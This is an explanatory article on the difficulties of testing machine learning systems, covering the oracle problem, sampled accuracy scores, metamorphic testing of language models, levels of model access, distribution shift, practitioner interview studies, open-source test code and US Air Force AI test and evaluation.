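# Why developers struggle to test machine learning systems

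## How testing a learned system differs from testing ordinary software

In machine learning, a program works out its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote by hand. Spam filters, chatbots, self-driving cars and programs that read X-rays depend on it. The part whose behaviour comes from data is called the model, and ordinary code feeds it inputs and acts on its outputs. Testing means much the same for these systems as for any other software. *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers by Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), defines it as any activity that looks for differences between how a system behaves and how its makers require it to behave.

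Developers of machine learning systems repeatedly report three difficulties: they have no agreed procedure for testing, test conditions differ from conditions of use, and they can often examine the system only through its inputs and outputs. All three stem from how a model is made, and a comparison with testing ordinary software shows this most clearly.

### An ordinary test, and the missing oracle

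Suppose a car park charges two dollars for each hour or part of an hour, and a programmer writes a function that turns minutes into a price. A tester runs it with an input of 190 minutes and expects eight dollars, because 190 minutes is three full hours and part of a fourth. If the function returns six, the test fails, and the tester has good reason to look for a line that rounds the hours down instead of up.

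The expected output came from outside the program, from the rule about hours begun. A test oracle is whatever tells the tester whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and sorts oracles by where they come from. A specified oracle comes from a formal description of what the program should do, such as the tariff. A derived oracle comes from some other artefact, such as the output of an earlier version. An implicit oracle needs almost no knowledge of the program's purpose, since a crash is a fault in nearly any program. Where none of these exists, a person has to judge each output, which remains slow even when a computer generates the test inputs by the million. The difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones is called the oracle problem.

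In 1982, before machine learning was widely used, Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, for which the tester has no practical way to work out the right answer. Scientific calculations are the usual example, because people write these programs to find answers they don't already have. Weyuker's workaround was the pseudo-oracle, which *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes as running several programs that meet the same specification on the same inputs and checking whether their outputs disagree.

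Now suppose the car park installs cameras, and a model decides from each picture whether a parking bay is empty or occupied. Nobody can write down the rule that separates pictures of empty bays from pictures of occupied ones, so people label thousands of examples, and a training program adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels. Ben Braiek and Khomh described this in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) as a move from deduction to induction. A programmer starts from rules and writes code that follows them, while a learning algorithm infers the rules from data. The resulting model has no complete specification and, for some critical behaviours, no source code. A person can judge most pictures at a glance, but no document settles whether a bay with a shopping trolley in it is occupied, and the model will return an answer anyway. The standards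 body ISO names the oracle problem as the main challenge in testing AI-based systems.

Testers keep some of the labelled pictures out of training, as a test set, and count how often the model's output matches the label. The data then serve as the oracle, as Seca (2021) points out in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, and data can misrepresent the problem. A wrong label, for example, makes a correct answer count as a failure. Labels also cost money, and they may not exist for products built on language models (models that produce text from text, such as those behind chatbots). Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that a team using a ready-made model never had to collect labelled data for training, so it usually has none for testing. Many such products also allow several good answers to one question, and two labellers may disagree about which outputs are correct.

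### A score computed from a sample

A tester of the parking tariff also tries only some inputs. The rule connects them, though. If the function is right at 60, 61 and 120 minutes, the tester can read the code and see that nothing special happens at 87. No rule of that kind connects one picture of a parking bay to the next, so the tester has to fall back on statistics. Zhang and colleagues define the correctness of a model *h* as a probability:

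E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for x drawn from D

Here *x* is an input, *h(x)* is the model's output, *c(x)* is the true answer, and *D* is the distribution of future inputs, that is, the mix of cases the model will meet. Nobody has the future inputs. The tester therefore computes a stand-in from *m* labelled examples:

Ê(h) = (number of examples where the output matches the label) / m

The stand-in is a fair estimate only if the *m* examples come from the same mix *D*.

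Developers also treat a percentage differently from a pass or a fail. A wrong price at 190 minutes is a bug, and somebody fixes it. A model that is right 97% of the time fails three tests in every hundred, and its developers may well release it. The percentage does not show which three it fails, though that matters a good deal. Rostamzadeh, Hutchinson and colleagues (2021) object in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that the usual score gives every example and every mistake the same weight. A missed stop sign counts the same whether or not there are pedestrians beside it, and a system with 99% accuracy can have severe faults in the remaining 1%. They recommend that developers write test cases for particular rare situations and rank them by the harm a failure would do. That helps with situations somebody has thought of, but showing that a dangerous failure is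 rare can take an enormous number of trials, as the makers of self-driving cars discovered.

Testers of ordinary software can measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, for instance the share of its lines that have run at least once. This measure is close to useless for a typical neural network, because the same code runs for every input and a single input exercises nearly all of it. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues listed the agreed measure for machine learning as "unknown".

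### After a test fails

Suppose the model classifies a parking bay as empty when it contains a motorcycle. The code has no rule that excludes motorcycles, so the developer has to consider other causes. The training pictures may have contained too few motorcycles, the labellers may have disagreed about them, or the code that shrinks each picture before the model receives it may blur small objects away. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that with *n* possible faults in the data and *m* in the model, a developer faces *n* × *m* combinations. Twenty data faults and 30 model faults would make 600, and faults in the code that implements the model add to that. Fixing an error is even harder for a team that builds on another company's language model. The team can reword its instructions to the model or filter the outputs, Terragni notes, but the cause may lie among billions of parameters learned from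 data the team never saw.

When an image classifier does badly on motorcycles, the usual fix is to add pictures of motorcycles and train it again. In ordinary software, a change to how a program rounds hours should not affect the login page, and a programmer can often confirm this by reading the code. Retraining can change all of a model's parameters, and every output depends on them, so a model that improves on motorcycles may get worse on vans. The total score may not show this, because a model can score 97% before and after retraining but fail on a different 3% of cases. A regression test, which repeats earlier tests after a change to check that what worked still works, therefore has to cover everything the model does and compare results case by case.

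Some models also give different outputs for the same input. A trained image classifier usually does not, unless it keeps learning in use. A language model generally picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, and some language models vary slightly even with randomness set to zero. For such a model, one passed test shows only that it can give a good answer. To learn how often it does, the tester has to repeat the test and report the pass rate.

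### Metamorphic testing

In 1998 T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed a way to test a program without knowing the right answer to any single input. The tester writes a rule, called a metamorphic relation, that states how the output should change, or that it should stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, the sine of 1.234 must equal the sine of π − 1.234, so a program that returns different values for the two (beyond rounding) has a fault. Once the tester has written the relation, a computer can apply it to as many unlabelled inputs as the budget allows.

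In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, whether the second of two sentences follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). GPT-4 answered "neutral". They then paraphrased the input and asked again. The answer should have stayed the same, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, but GPT-4 answered "entailment".

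At least one of those answers is wrong, and the tester knows it without a label. Somebody has to read the sentences to find out which one. In this case "neutral" was right, because the hypothesis said a man was performing and the premise didn't rule out that he was playing at home. The violation also doesn't show what caused the error.

All of this assumes that the paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original. Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests with 36 relations on three language models from 2023 and 2024, and on average 18% of the tests violated the relation. When they checked more than 900 violations by hand, about 62% were real errors. The most common source of false alarms was the change to the input. For example, a routine that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, so a different answer was hardly the model's fault. Other false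 alarms came from comparing outputs. Testing free text requires deciding whether two differently worded answers are equivalent, and Cho and colleagues left that to a second model that scores similarity, whose mistakes then count as failures of the model under test.

To check how much chance affected the results, Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. About 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% in all ten, while about 8% never failed again. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern for the method. That seems fair for failure rates over thousands of tests, but it is less reassuring for a developer deciding whether to act on one failed test.

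A passing test proves less than a failing one. The data in this experiment happened to have labels, so Cho and colleagues could check what the relations missed. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held although the first answer did not match its label, often because the model was wrong in the same way twice. In another 10%, the first answer was wrong and the relation failed too, so the relations flagged roughly a quarter of the wrong first answers. In a further 11% of all the tests, the relation failed although the first answer was right, probably because the model got the altered input wrong, an error the labelled test could not have caught. Newer models may well do better on all these figures, but any model that is consistently wrong can still pass. For example, a car park model that calls every bay empty passes every test in which the answer should stay the same.

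For this reason, Terragni suggests using the method mainly as an alarm. A team writes five to ten relations for its own product, reruns them whenever the model or the instructions change, and watches the failure rate. A steady share of false alarms does little harm because the team is looking for a jump in that rate.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box testing

A car park owner who bought the camera system from a supplier can only show it pictures and read off the answers. This is black-box testing, which uses just the inputs and outputs. White-box testing also examines the system's internals, and grey-box testing uses partial knowledge of them. The terms come from ordinary software. The entry *White Box Testing* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, contrasts tests of a program's internal structure with tests of its functionality. In the same glossary, *focused testing*,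 another name for grey-box testing, assumes some knowledge of that structure.

A model's internals are mostly numbers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what a tester can do at each level of access. With black-box access, a tester can run a test set or search by hand for inputs that cause failures. Grey-box access might add the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, which can guide the search. With white-box access, the tester can calculate which small change to an input would do the most damage, study which internal parts produce a behaviour, or train the model further to check for dormant abilities. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. White-box access does not include these, so a tester who has every parameter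 may still be unable to find out whether the test pictures were among the training pictures.

The level of access someone has to a model depends largely on who built it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, gives typical cases in which the model's owner has white-box access, a company that deploys a supplier's model has grey-box access, and an outside regulator has black-box access. Grey-box access has a slightly different meaning here, because the deploying company knows the system around the model well, from the logs, the instructions to the model and the records of its actions, but hardly knows the model itself.

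Casper and colleagues argue that purely black-box tests cannot cover all possible inputs, so testers must guess which ones matter. Testers also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so a harmless answer may come from either. They add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct those particular answers without fixing the underlying flaw. They compare black-box evaluation to judging software without reading or changing its source code. The comparison is useful up to a point, but it overstates the benefit of white-box access. A developer can find a program's rules by reading its source code, but a model's parameters are a very long list of numbers that the developer must also study through experiments.

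### Offline testing, online testing and distribution shift

Developers can do all the testing described so far on stored data before release, which is called offline testing. Online testing takes place during live use. Developers may monitor the running system for breaches of its requirements, or run an A/B test, in which some users get the old model and others the new one, and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why developers need both offline and online testing. Stored data usually don't fully represent future data. Offline tests also leave out problems such as lost data and slow connections, and they can't measure what users do with the output. The drawback of online testing is that its failures affect real people. A driver sent to an occupied bay has to turn around, and failures in a hospital or on a motorway have more serious consequences.

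A model's operating environment consists of the users, data, equipment, surroundings and other software involved in its real use. A distribution shift occurs when the mix of cases in that environment differs from the mix in the test data. The test result can then be an unreliable guide to the model's performance there, even if nothing is wrong with the model, the code or the labels.

Suppose the car park model gets 1% of daytime pictures and 21% of night pictures wrong. Its developer tests it on a set in which 10% of the pictures were taken at night. The supplier then installs it at a site that is busy in the evenings, where half the pictures are taken at night.

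| | Share of night pictures | Errors by day | Errors by night | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10% | 0.9 × 1% = 0.9% | 0.1 × 21% = 2.1% | 3% |
| New site | 50% | 0.5 × 1% = 0.5% | 0.5 × 21% = 10.5% | 11% |

The model is the same in both rows. Every ten extra points of night pictures add two points of error.

A larger test set does not fix this if its pictures still come from the old mix. With 1,000 pictures drawn at random from that mix, the usual 95% margin around the 3% is about 1.1 points either way, so the developer would report an error between 1.9% and 4.1%. With 100,000 pictures, the margin shrinks to about 0.1 points, and the reported range narrows to between 2.9% and 3.1%. The error at the new site is still 11%. In terms of the formulas above, Ê(h) is now an excellent estimate of E(h) when *D* is the old mix, but the developer needs E(h) when *D* is the mix at the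 new site.

Reporting day and night separately, then weighting the two error rates by the mix at the new site, would help more and gives the correct 11%. Extra night pictures are also worth collecting, because a test set of 1,000 pictures with the old mix has only about 100 from the night, which leaves a margin of some 8 points either way on the 21%. Weighting the results this way works only if the developer suspected that light matters, recorded it for each picture, and knows how busy the new site is after dark. The 21% night error rate must also hold at the new site. If the lamps there are dimmer or the camera is mounted lower, the night error may be 30% or 40%, and reweighting the old results will not reveal it. The developer would need labelled night pictures from the site itself.

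## What developers say about testing, and what their test code contains

Researchers have questioned thousands of people who build products around trained models, most of them since 2019, and a few researchers have read the test code. In interviews, developers talk mostly about judging a model's outputs, but the tests in their code mostly check the ordinary software around the model.

### Fifty studies pooled

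Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, pooled 50 interview and survey studies from 2010 to 2022. They included papers that had questioned practitioners across several teams and excluded those concerned only with how data scientists build models. They extracted 520 passages in which practitioners reported a difficulty, sorted them into groups, and revised the groups until everyone involved was satisfied. They then counted how many papers had contributed to each group. Six of the groups relate to testing.

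| Reported difficulty | Papers, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Testing and debugging a model that has no specification | 19 |
| Monitoring and planning for change, often left until after launch | 15 |
| Assessing fairness, security and safety without a standard process | 9 |
| Testing how models, pipelines and the whole system work together | 8 |
| Live data that differ from the training data, with little support for noticing | 7 |
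| Testing and monitoring models in production | 5 |

The 19 papers in this group describe the oracle problem as developers encounter it in practice. Nobody expects a model to be right every time, so a team has to decide how many mistakes to accept and of what kind, which practitioners found hard. They also had trouble collecting test data that resembled real use and getting labels for it. Models often fail silently, giving a wrong answer where an ordinary program might crash.

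Eight papers concern the system beyond the model, including the pipeline, which is the chain of programs that prepares data, trains the model and puts it into service. A system can fail even when its model is right. For example, the car park model might correctly classify a bay as occupied while the entrance sign still shows it as free, and testing the model alone would not catch the error. Nahar and colleagues were surprised that so few papers raised problems of this kind. They suggest that practitioners may not find system testing hard, or that most organisations may not have got far enough to think about it. The second explanation looks more likely, since six of the eight papers treat the lack of such testing as a problem.

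These counts measure how many papers mention a difficulty, not how many developers have it or how much damage it does. A paper adds one to a count whether it reports a rare fault that injures someone or a common nuisance. The original studies also covered different questions, and some reported difficulties with fairness because they were specifically about fairness. Nahar and colleagues therefore warn against assuming a problem was absent because a paper doesn't mention it.

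The way the papers are grouped also affects how common a problem appears. Only five papers are listed under testing in production, but the groups on monitoring and changed data also include problems with live models, and 18 different papers appear in at least one of the three groups. That is nearly as many as the 19 on missing specifications, although some of the 18 may be included only because they discuss planning for change.

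The number of people is also less certain than it looks. Nahar and colleagues count more than 4,758 practitioners, from 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses. Seven of the papers gave no figure, so the true number of responses is higher, but the same person may have taken part in several studies, and nobody can tell how often that happened.

### Deciding when a model is good enough

Most of these studies rely on what people remember or choose to say about their work. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) came a little closer to observing that work in *Faulty or Ready?*, where they asked 18 practitioners from 17 organisations to talk through what they would do with a hypothetical unfinished project. An intern has built a model to help blind people understand which room they are in, by sorting pictures into bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms. The intern has left,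 and the company wants to know whether the model is ready for release.

The participants received the model's accuracy on the test set, a few example pictures with the model's answers, and a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often a model mistakes one class for another. Balayn and colleagues had also planted flaws. For instance, every living room in the training pictures had a television, and no other room did. A model could learn to identify living rooms by their televisions and still do well on test pictures from the same source.

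Most participants started with the most frequent kinds of mistake, but they disagreed about when to stop. One wanted accuracy above 95%, because the users were blind and safety came first. Another would have compared the model with existing ones, and a third would have compared it with how often people agree with each other about the same pictures. Several left the decision to the client or a domain expert. None had a precise way to judge how serious a failure was, or when a gain on one class of room made up for a loss on another. Two competent developers could therefore see the same results and disagree about whether to release the model.

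Balayn and colleagues conclude that the process is subjective and unstandardised, but they don't recommend a single standard, because the right threshold depends on the use. That point about thresholds is fair, but it is a less persuasive reason for having no common procedure, since a team could still be expected to write down its threshold and its reasons before seeing the score.

To find out why the model made mistakes, the participants mostly looked at pictures one at a time. Some also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output. One participant noticed an unusual bed in a misclassified bedroom and guessed that the training data needed more unusual beds. Only three of the 18 participants described testing such a guess before acting on it, for example by covering part of a picture and checking whether the output changed. The others would typically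 have altered the data or the settings, trained the model again and looked for an improvement. Even if the score went up, they wouldn't know whether their guess had been right, because retraining changes so much else about the model.

*Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022) draws on 87 survey responses from practitioners and interviews with seven senior people at well-known IT companies. These respondents, too, analysed test results mainly through metrics and added qualitative checks based on their own experience.

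Teams also have to decide which qualities to score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assurance for Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 15 practitioners, each from a different organisation, and asked them to grade 11 qualities of an AI system for importance on a scale of one to five. Ten gave correctness the highest grade and four gave it the second-highest. Fairness did worst, with eight giving it the lowest grade and two the highest.

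The interviewees who cared about fairness were those whose models took demographic data as an input. Others considered it irrelevant to their work, including some whose companies collected demographic data but did not feed it to the model. But a model that never receives anyone's race can still treat racial groups differently if it receives postcodes, and a team will not know this is happening unless it tests for it.

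Even correctness can be hard to determine. One of Wang's interviewees worked on recommendations and search, where there is no true order of results to compare with the model's. The team used business measures instead, such as how often users clicked or bought something. Those figures are easy to collect, but they measure what sells, and a user may click on a result that turns out to be useless.

### Getting test data that resemble real use

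In *What is Software Quality for AI Engineers?* (Golendukhina, Lenarduzzi and Felderer, 2022), eight of ten small Austrian companies named data handling as a problem. Their complaints were about poor labels, badly composed datasets and the work of preparing data. One company estimated that preparation and cleaning took 80% of the effort. The study was meant to examine code quality, but interviewees found it hard to separate that from data and model quality. The study is one of the 50 papers that Nahar and colleagues pooled, so it can illustrate their counts but is not independent evidence for them.

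Rare events make testing harder. An interviewee in Wang's study who worked on financial risk said that fraud made up 0.01% of the transactions in the team's data. At that rate, a random test set of 100,000 transactions would contain about ten frauds. A model that never flags anything would be right 99.99% of the time, and a model that catches eight of the ten might just have been lucky. The frauds also come in many types, so most types would not appear in the test set. The team could add known frauds to get a steadier estimate, but then it would need to account for the test set's higher share of fraud.

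Some developers overlook the difference between test conditions and conditions of use even when it is easy to see. Balayn and colleagues told their 18 participants that an intern had collected pictures from the web, which tend to be bright, professional shots of attractive rooms. The users would take their own pictures at home. Only two participants, both very experienced, worried about how this difference would affect the model. Several others dismissed the issue because they would try to get representative training data anyway. Among participants with moderate or long experience in computer vision, three quarters discussed looking for hidden failures only when the interviewer prompted them.

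The participants had about an hour and no working model to try, and some might have noticed the problem during a real project. But the hint was strong, and a test set drawn from the same web pictures would not have revealed the problem, so somebody had to anticipate it.

*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, held between February and April 2021. One pointed out that a model of disease risk built on ten-year-old data no longer represents current risks and needs at least recalibrating on new data. Another, who worked on autonomous systems, doubted that testing could ever be finished for a system that changes over time and depends on its sensors, and asked, "when do you have a complete assessment really?" A third described the standard method of testing on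 a labelled test set.

Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, but the interviewers had handed out a list of ethics principles that included both, so the figure doesn't show how many participants would have raised them unprompted. The study also covers a single research organisation. Some of its members regarded later use as somebody else's responsibility, a view that a company running its own product could hardly take. One said that whether a system still works in ten years is outside the developers' control.

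### Keeping up with changes to the model

A team that has chosen a threshold and found suitable data must do both again whenever the model changes. Li and colleagues identify two main problems in running tests, and both get worse with change. A system's components are entangled, so changing one can affect the others, and a new version of a model may do worse than the old one.

All 18 practitioners interviewed for *Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023) updated their models as they gathered more data or discovered new failures. An engineer at a chatbot company said the team's regression test set had grown so large that a rule allowing fewer than five failures made it very hard to improve anything. A team that retrains a model usually has to accept some new mistakes in exchange for fewer overall, and someone must decide which new mistakes are tolerable.

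Sometimes the model changes without the team doing anything. A company that made speech-training software used Google's service to transcribe recordings and relied on it to detect filler words such as "um". After an update, the service stopped detecting them. This was probably an improvement for most customers, since few people want every "um" transcribed, but the company had to move to Amazon's service.

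Cabrera and colleagues add that teams often ran evaluations inconsistently and in different tools, so they had no reliable record of earlier versions' performance to compare with a new model's. *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 developers from various fields and again finds that systems that keep changing are difficult to test. It also describes the workarounds developers use and the kinds of help they want.

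### Private tests, complaints and live use

Developers have no agreed procedure for testing, so they make their own. All 18 of Cabrera's interviewees worked to improve an overall score such as accuracy, and 11 also made up inputs to see where the model would fail. Ten built test sets for particular behaviours. A company that made a voice assistant, for example, kept sets of common typing errors with the right outputs and ran them before each release. The other eight did no testing of this kind, though all of them wanted to do more. One said there was no easy way to set it up.

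None of the people who tested particular behaviours used a standard framework. They wrote their own scripts and web pages, mainly because existing tools did not suit their data or their type of model. Cabrera and colleagues had a reason to look for this gap, since they later built a general tool to fill it. But Balayn and colleagues, who had no such tool to offer, also found that practitioners almost never used researchers' published testing methods.

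Small samples like these can show what developers do, but they are poor for estimating how many do it. Eight people in Cabrera's study, 44% of the sample, did no behavioural testing, but that percentage is not a reliable estimate for developers in general. Cabrera and colleagues found their interviewees through social media, direct contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Balayn and colleagues also used their own network, as did Wang and colleagues, whose contacts then passed a follow-up survey on to coworkers. Golendukhina and colleagues started from a public list and tried to reach 95 suitable companies, ten of which agreed to take part. People willing to spend an hour discussing quality may well be more interested in it than most developers are. If so, the usual practice is worse than these studies suggest.

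Users find many of the failures that tests miss. In 12 of the 18 teams that Cabrera and colleagues asked about, customer service staff passed complaints on to the engineers. The complaints were often vague or described a single incident, and the engineers had trouble reproducing them. The voice assistant company dealt with this by setting up an internal website where anybody could enter an input and the output they expected. The team then ran each new model on these examples, so a complaint could become a regression test.

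Customer complaints can be useful, but depending on them is riskier. Nahar and colleagues report that some practitioners wait for customers to object to unfairness instead of looking for it themselves. A customer who gets a wrong transcript can see the mistake, but people whose loan applications a model has unfairly rejected usually cannot see how it treated other applicants, so they have no particular reason to complain.

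Other teams deliberately look for failures in live use. At a company that detects forged documents, people check some of the uploads that the model has marked as highly suspicious, and the forgeries they confirm go into the next round of training. Wang and colleagues call this live auditing. It supplies fresh, real examples of a rare event, but forgeries that look genuine to the model never reach a human checker. The audit can therefore show how many alarms are false, but not how many forgeries the model misses. Also checking a random sample of unsuspicious documents would help, although the sample would have to be large because forgeries are rare.

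Practitioners in the pooled studies gave further reasons why testing in production is hard. Measurements taken in live use depend on the users and the environment as well as the model. If sales fall after an update, the model may be worse, or the drop may be seasonal. Meaningful results take a long time to get, and practitioners knew of no sure way to tell that a live model was underperforming.

### What eleven projects put in their test files

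Test code provides a check on these accounts because it does not depend on anyone's memory. For *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023), Openja, Khomh and colleagues took the 500 most popular of nearly 30,000 GitHub projects. They removed toolkits, documentation and projects without an identifiable model, and required at least five test files, a year of activity and a release, which left 138 projects. Eleven of these had tests in Python or C/C++, the languages the researchers had chosen to study. The eleven included Apollo, a platform for self-driving cars, the speech recognition program DeepSpeech, and paperless-ng, which sorts scanned documents.

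The researchers randomly sampled test cases from each project, 1,588 in all, and six people read and labelled them. Experts then sorted the testing strategies into white-box, grey-box and black-box by how much each relied on knowledge of the code.

About 69% of the tests were grey-box, 23% white-box and 16% black-box. The figures add up to more than 100% because one test could use several strategies.

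Many of the grey-box tests gave the program bad input on purpose. One passed the word "unknown" to a function that expected an image's pixel values, and checked that the function raised the right kind of error. Another common kind, about 17% of all tests, accepted any result close enough to the expected one, because random steps in training and calculations with decimal fractions produce small differences. Some white-box tests checked that values inside the program stayed within a set range. Some black-box tests in paperless-ng uploaded valid and invalid documents and compared the results.

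One such test, from Apollo, builds the polynomial 1 + 2x² + 3x³ + 5x⁵ and checks, among other things, that its value is 11 when x is 1. The test has a perfect oracle because anyone can calculate the correct value. It is useful because a self-driving car needs correct arithmetic, but it has no bearing on whether a model in the car recognises a pedestrian.

Some tests came closer to checking learned behaviour. Apollo's code included checks on how confident a model must be before the system accepts a detected object, but tests that look for the best such threshold made up only about 0.5% of the total. Openja and colleagues also report tests for bias and fairness, at 6% in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision. Those figures probably overstate the attention to fair treatment, because the category also includes tests of "inductive bias", the assumptions built into a learning method.

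Averaged across strategies, only about 1% of tests covered the system as a whole, compared with 20% for training and 4% for deployment. This agrees with interviews in which practitioners said system testing was neglected, although open-source projects often have no live service of their own to test.

How the study selected files limits what it can show about model testing. Openja and colleagues collected files with "test" at the beginning or end of their names, which is how programmers usually label ordinary software tests. A script that scores a trained model on held-out pictures may well have a different kind of name, and the search would have missed it. The study excluded projects with fewer than five test files, so the eleven it examined are probably better tested than most. They also can't represent commercial products, whose test code is rarely public.

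### How far developers test models as black boxes

Openja and colleagues classified tests by knowledge of the code, without considering the numbers that a model learns in training. A test of the function that resizes a picture can therefore count as white-box even if nobody can explain why the model then classifies the picture as a kitchen. This explains most of the apparent conflict between their results, in which black-box tests were the smallest category, and the claim that developers can often examine a system only through its inputs and outputs.

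The interviews are better evidence about the learned part, and they show that developers rely heavily on its outputs. Overall scores, made-up inputs and special test sets all involve running the model and checking what it returns. Developers sometimes look inside the model too. Balayn's participants watched how the error changed during training and used saliency maps, which usually require access to the model's internals. A few experts checked the general shape of these maps for signs that the model had memorised its training pictures. Most participants used the maps for narrower purposes, and one stopped looking at them once accuracy reached 99.9%.

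Practitioners in the pooled study mentioned that models are hard to interpret, which makes it hard to explain an error after finding one. None of the testing difficulties in the study was about lack of access to a model. Many of these teams trained their own models, so more access would not have helped them.

Some practitioners do not regard black-box testing as a drawback. Wang and colleagues also surveyed practitioners about a list of proposed good practices and received 50 responses. One item was that testers of AI systems need more expertise in algorithms than other testers do. On average respondents leaned towards agreeing, but 14% disagreed. One commented that a tester may know nothing about the implementation, and another that expertise is unnecessary if experts have prepared the procedure well. The second argument depends on experts having such a procedure, and most of the developers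 in these studies were still devising their own.

Teams that buy a model from a supplier may have to test it without seeing its code or parameters. The speech-training company was in this position when it chose a transcription service. Its staff recorded some speech, sent the recordings to each candidate service and compared the transcripts.

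## The US Air Force: long-established test procedures that do not fit AI

Most developers in the interview studies had to devise their own way of testing. The US Air Force, by contrast, has had written test procedures, test pilots, test ranges and permanent staff for decades. Even so, the National Academies report *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that the service had no standard, repeatable way to test AI.

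### How the Air Force tests an aircraft

The Air Force set up a central test organisation in 1951, partly to reduce accidents. One of its wings, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, flies over 7,400 missions a year, more than 1,900 of them tests.

For a new radar that must detect a fighter aircraft 150 kilometres away, for example, the office managing the purchase writes a test master plan. The plan sets out the required performance, how testers will judge the results, and when to decide whether to continue.

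Developmental testing checks whether the radar meets its technical specification and is safe to fly. Engineers test the parts, then the whole radar, and then fly it over a test range whose instruments track both aircraft. These instruments give the true distance, so the testers have an oracle. Operational testing then checks whether ordinary crews can carry out their missions with the radar in conditions close to combat. A radar that detects fighters at 150 kilometres can still fail operational testing if crews can't read its display under pressure.

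For aircraft, these phases traditionally don't overlap. A radar that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. Once a radar passes both, the Air Force can send it to ordinary units. Often years later, the service declares "full operational capability", which marks the end of testing and development.

This sequence relies on a fixed configuration. The squadron's radar has the same design as the one tested on the range, and if the manufacturer changes it, testers know they have to test it again. Radar also follows known physical laws, so results at 100 and 150 kilometres are good evidence of how it will perform at 120.

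### What the National Academies committee found

Leaders of the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, asked for the study. They wanted the committee to compare their test methods with industry's, examine how AI can go wrong in operation or under attack, and identify research that might help. The committee interviewed test leaders and heard from Pentagon officials, defence contractors and the chip company NVIDIA. It also studied Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in surveillance images.

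The National Academies committee had little AI in service to examine. In April 2021 the department had 80 AI projects, 74 of them funded as research and development. As far as the committee could tell, the Air Force had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, although it may have made classified purchases.

The Air Force's testing of AI had "largely relied on ad hoc and bespoke processes". One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this". The lack of a procedure also made it harder for the committee to evaluate the Air Force's methods, as it had been asked to do.

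The projects the committee reviewed had mostly followed sound commercial practice, so their ad hoc testing was not necessarily careless. The committee objected that one-off methods are inconsistent and don't scale. Its evidence came mainly from interviews and briefings, which can show that a procedure is missing but not how many faults went undetected as a result.

The National Academies committee gave several reasons why the old procedures do not work for AI. For example, the Air Force might require a camera that identifies military vehicles to find 95% of them, but the result depends on the vehicles, the weather and the camouflage. The committee was certain that models would encounter conditions missing from their training data. When that happens, developers need pictures from the field to retrain the model, so operational use becomes part of development and the two test phases are no longer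 separate. An enemy may also alter vehicles to fool the camera, or tamper with the training data.

Commercial companies handle some of this by collecting data from live use and sending out improved models. But most of their tools are designed for a fast, constant connection, which a unit near the front may not have. The committee knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the Air Force's needs.

Many models stay the same until somebody retrains them, although the committee sometimes writes as though AI in service keeps learning by itself. Testers can therefore freeze the camera's configuration much as they would a radar's. Frequent updates are harder to handle. For systems that can contribute to lethal effects, the committee wanted a short operational test before each substantive update, possibly in simulation. It expected later versions to need less testing, depending on how much had changed.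 That would save time, but retraining can affect any of a model's answers, so testers would have to measure an update's effect before calling it minor.

Its main recommendation was to put a general or senior civilian in charge of AI testing across the department. An officer already held the title of chief of AI test and operations but lacked the authority to make changes on the necessary scale. The committee also recommended:

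- testing throughout a system's life, with money and staff to match;
- measures of how well people and AI work together;
- using the Pentagon AI office's playbooks until formal guidance appeared.

Some useful tools already existed. During Project Maven, one developer cut the time needed to evaluate a supplier's model from months to hours, using test data that the suppliers had not seen. But such tools mostly measured the accuracy of image models in isolation and did not yet fully cover the systems around them.

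### New guidance and smaller test offices

In 2023 the Pentagon had no formal, department-wide guidance on testing AI. An official from its operational test office, which sets policy for operational tests and reviews the results, told the committee that the office's established test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no proven replacements.

The office issued rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (December 2024). Under these rules, developers and testers share one test set so that they evaluate the model consistently. Testers also keep an independent set that developers never see, so nobody can tailor a model to it. The independent set must represent operational conditions, include unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs, and it should grow over time. Testers must also examine the model inside the complete system, with its operators, and keep testing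 after the system enters service.

However, the value of withheld data depends on how well someone has predicted future operations. The manual directs testers to existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning, and a real conflict may look different. The manual also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The office planned to add them once test procedures had matured.

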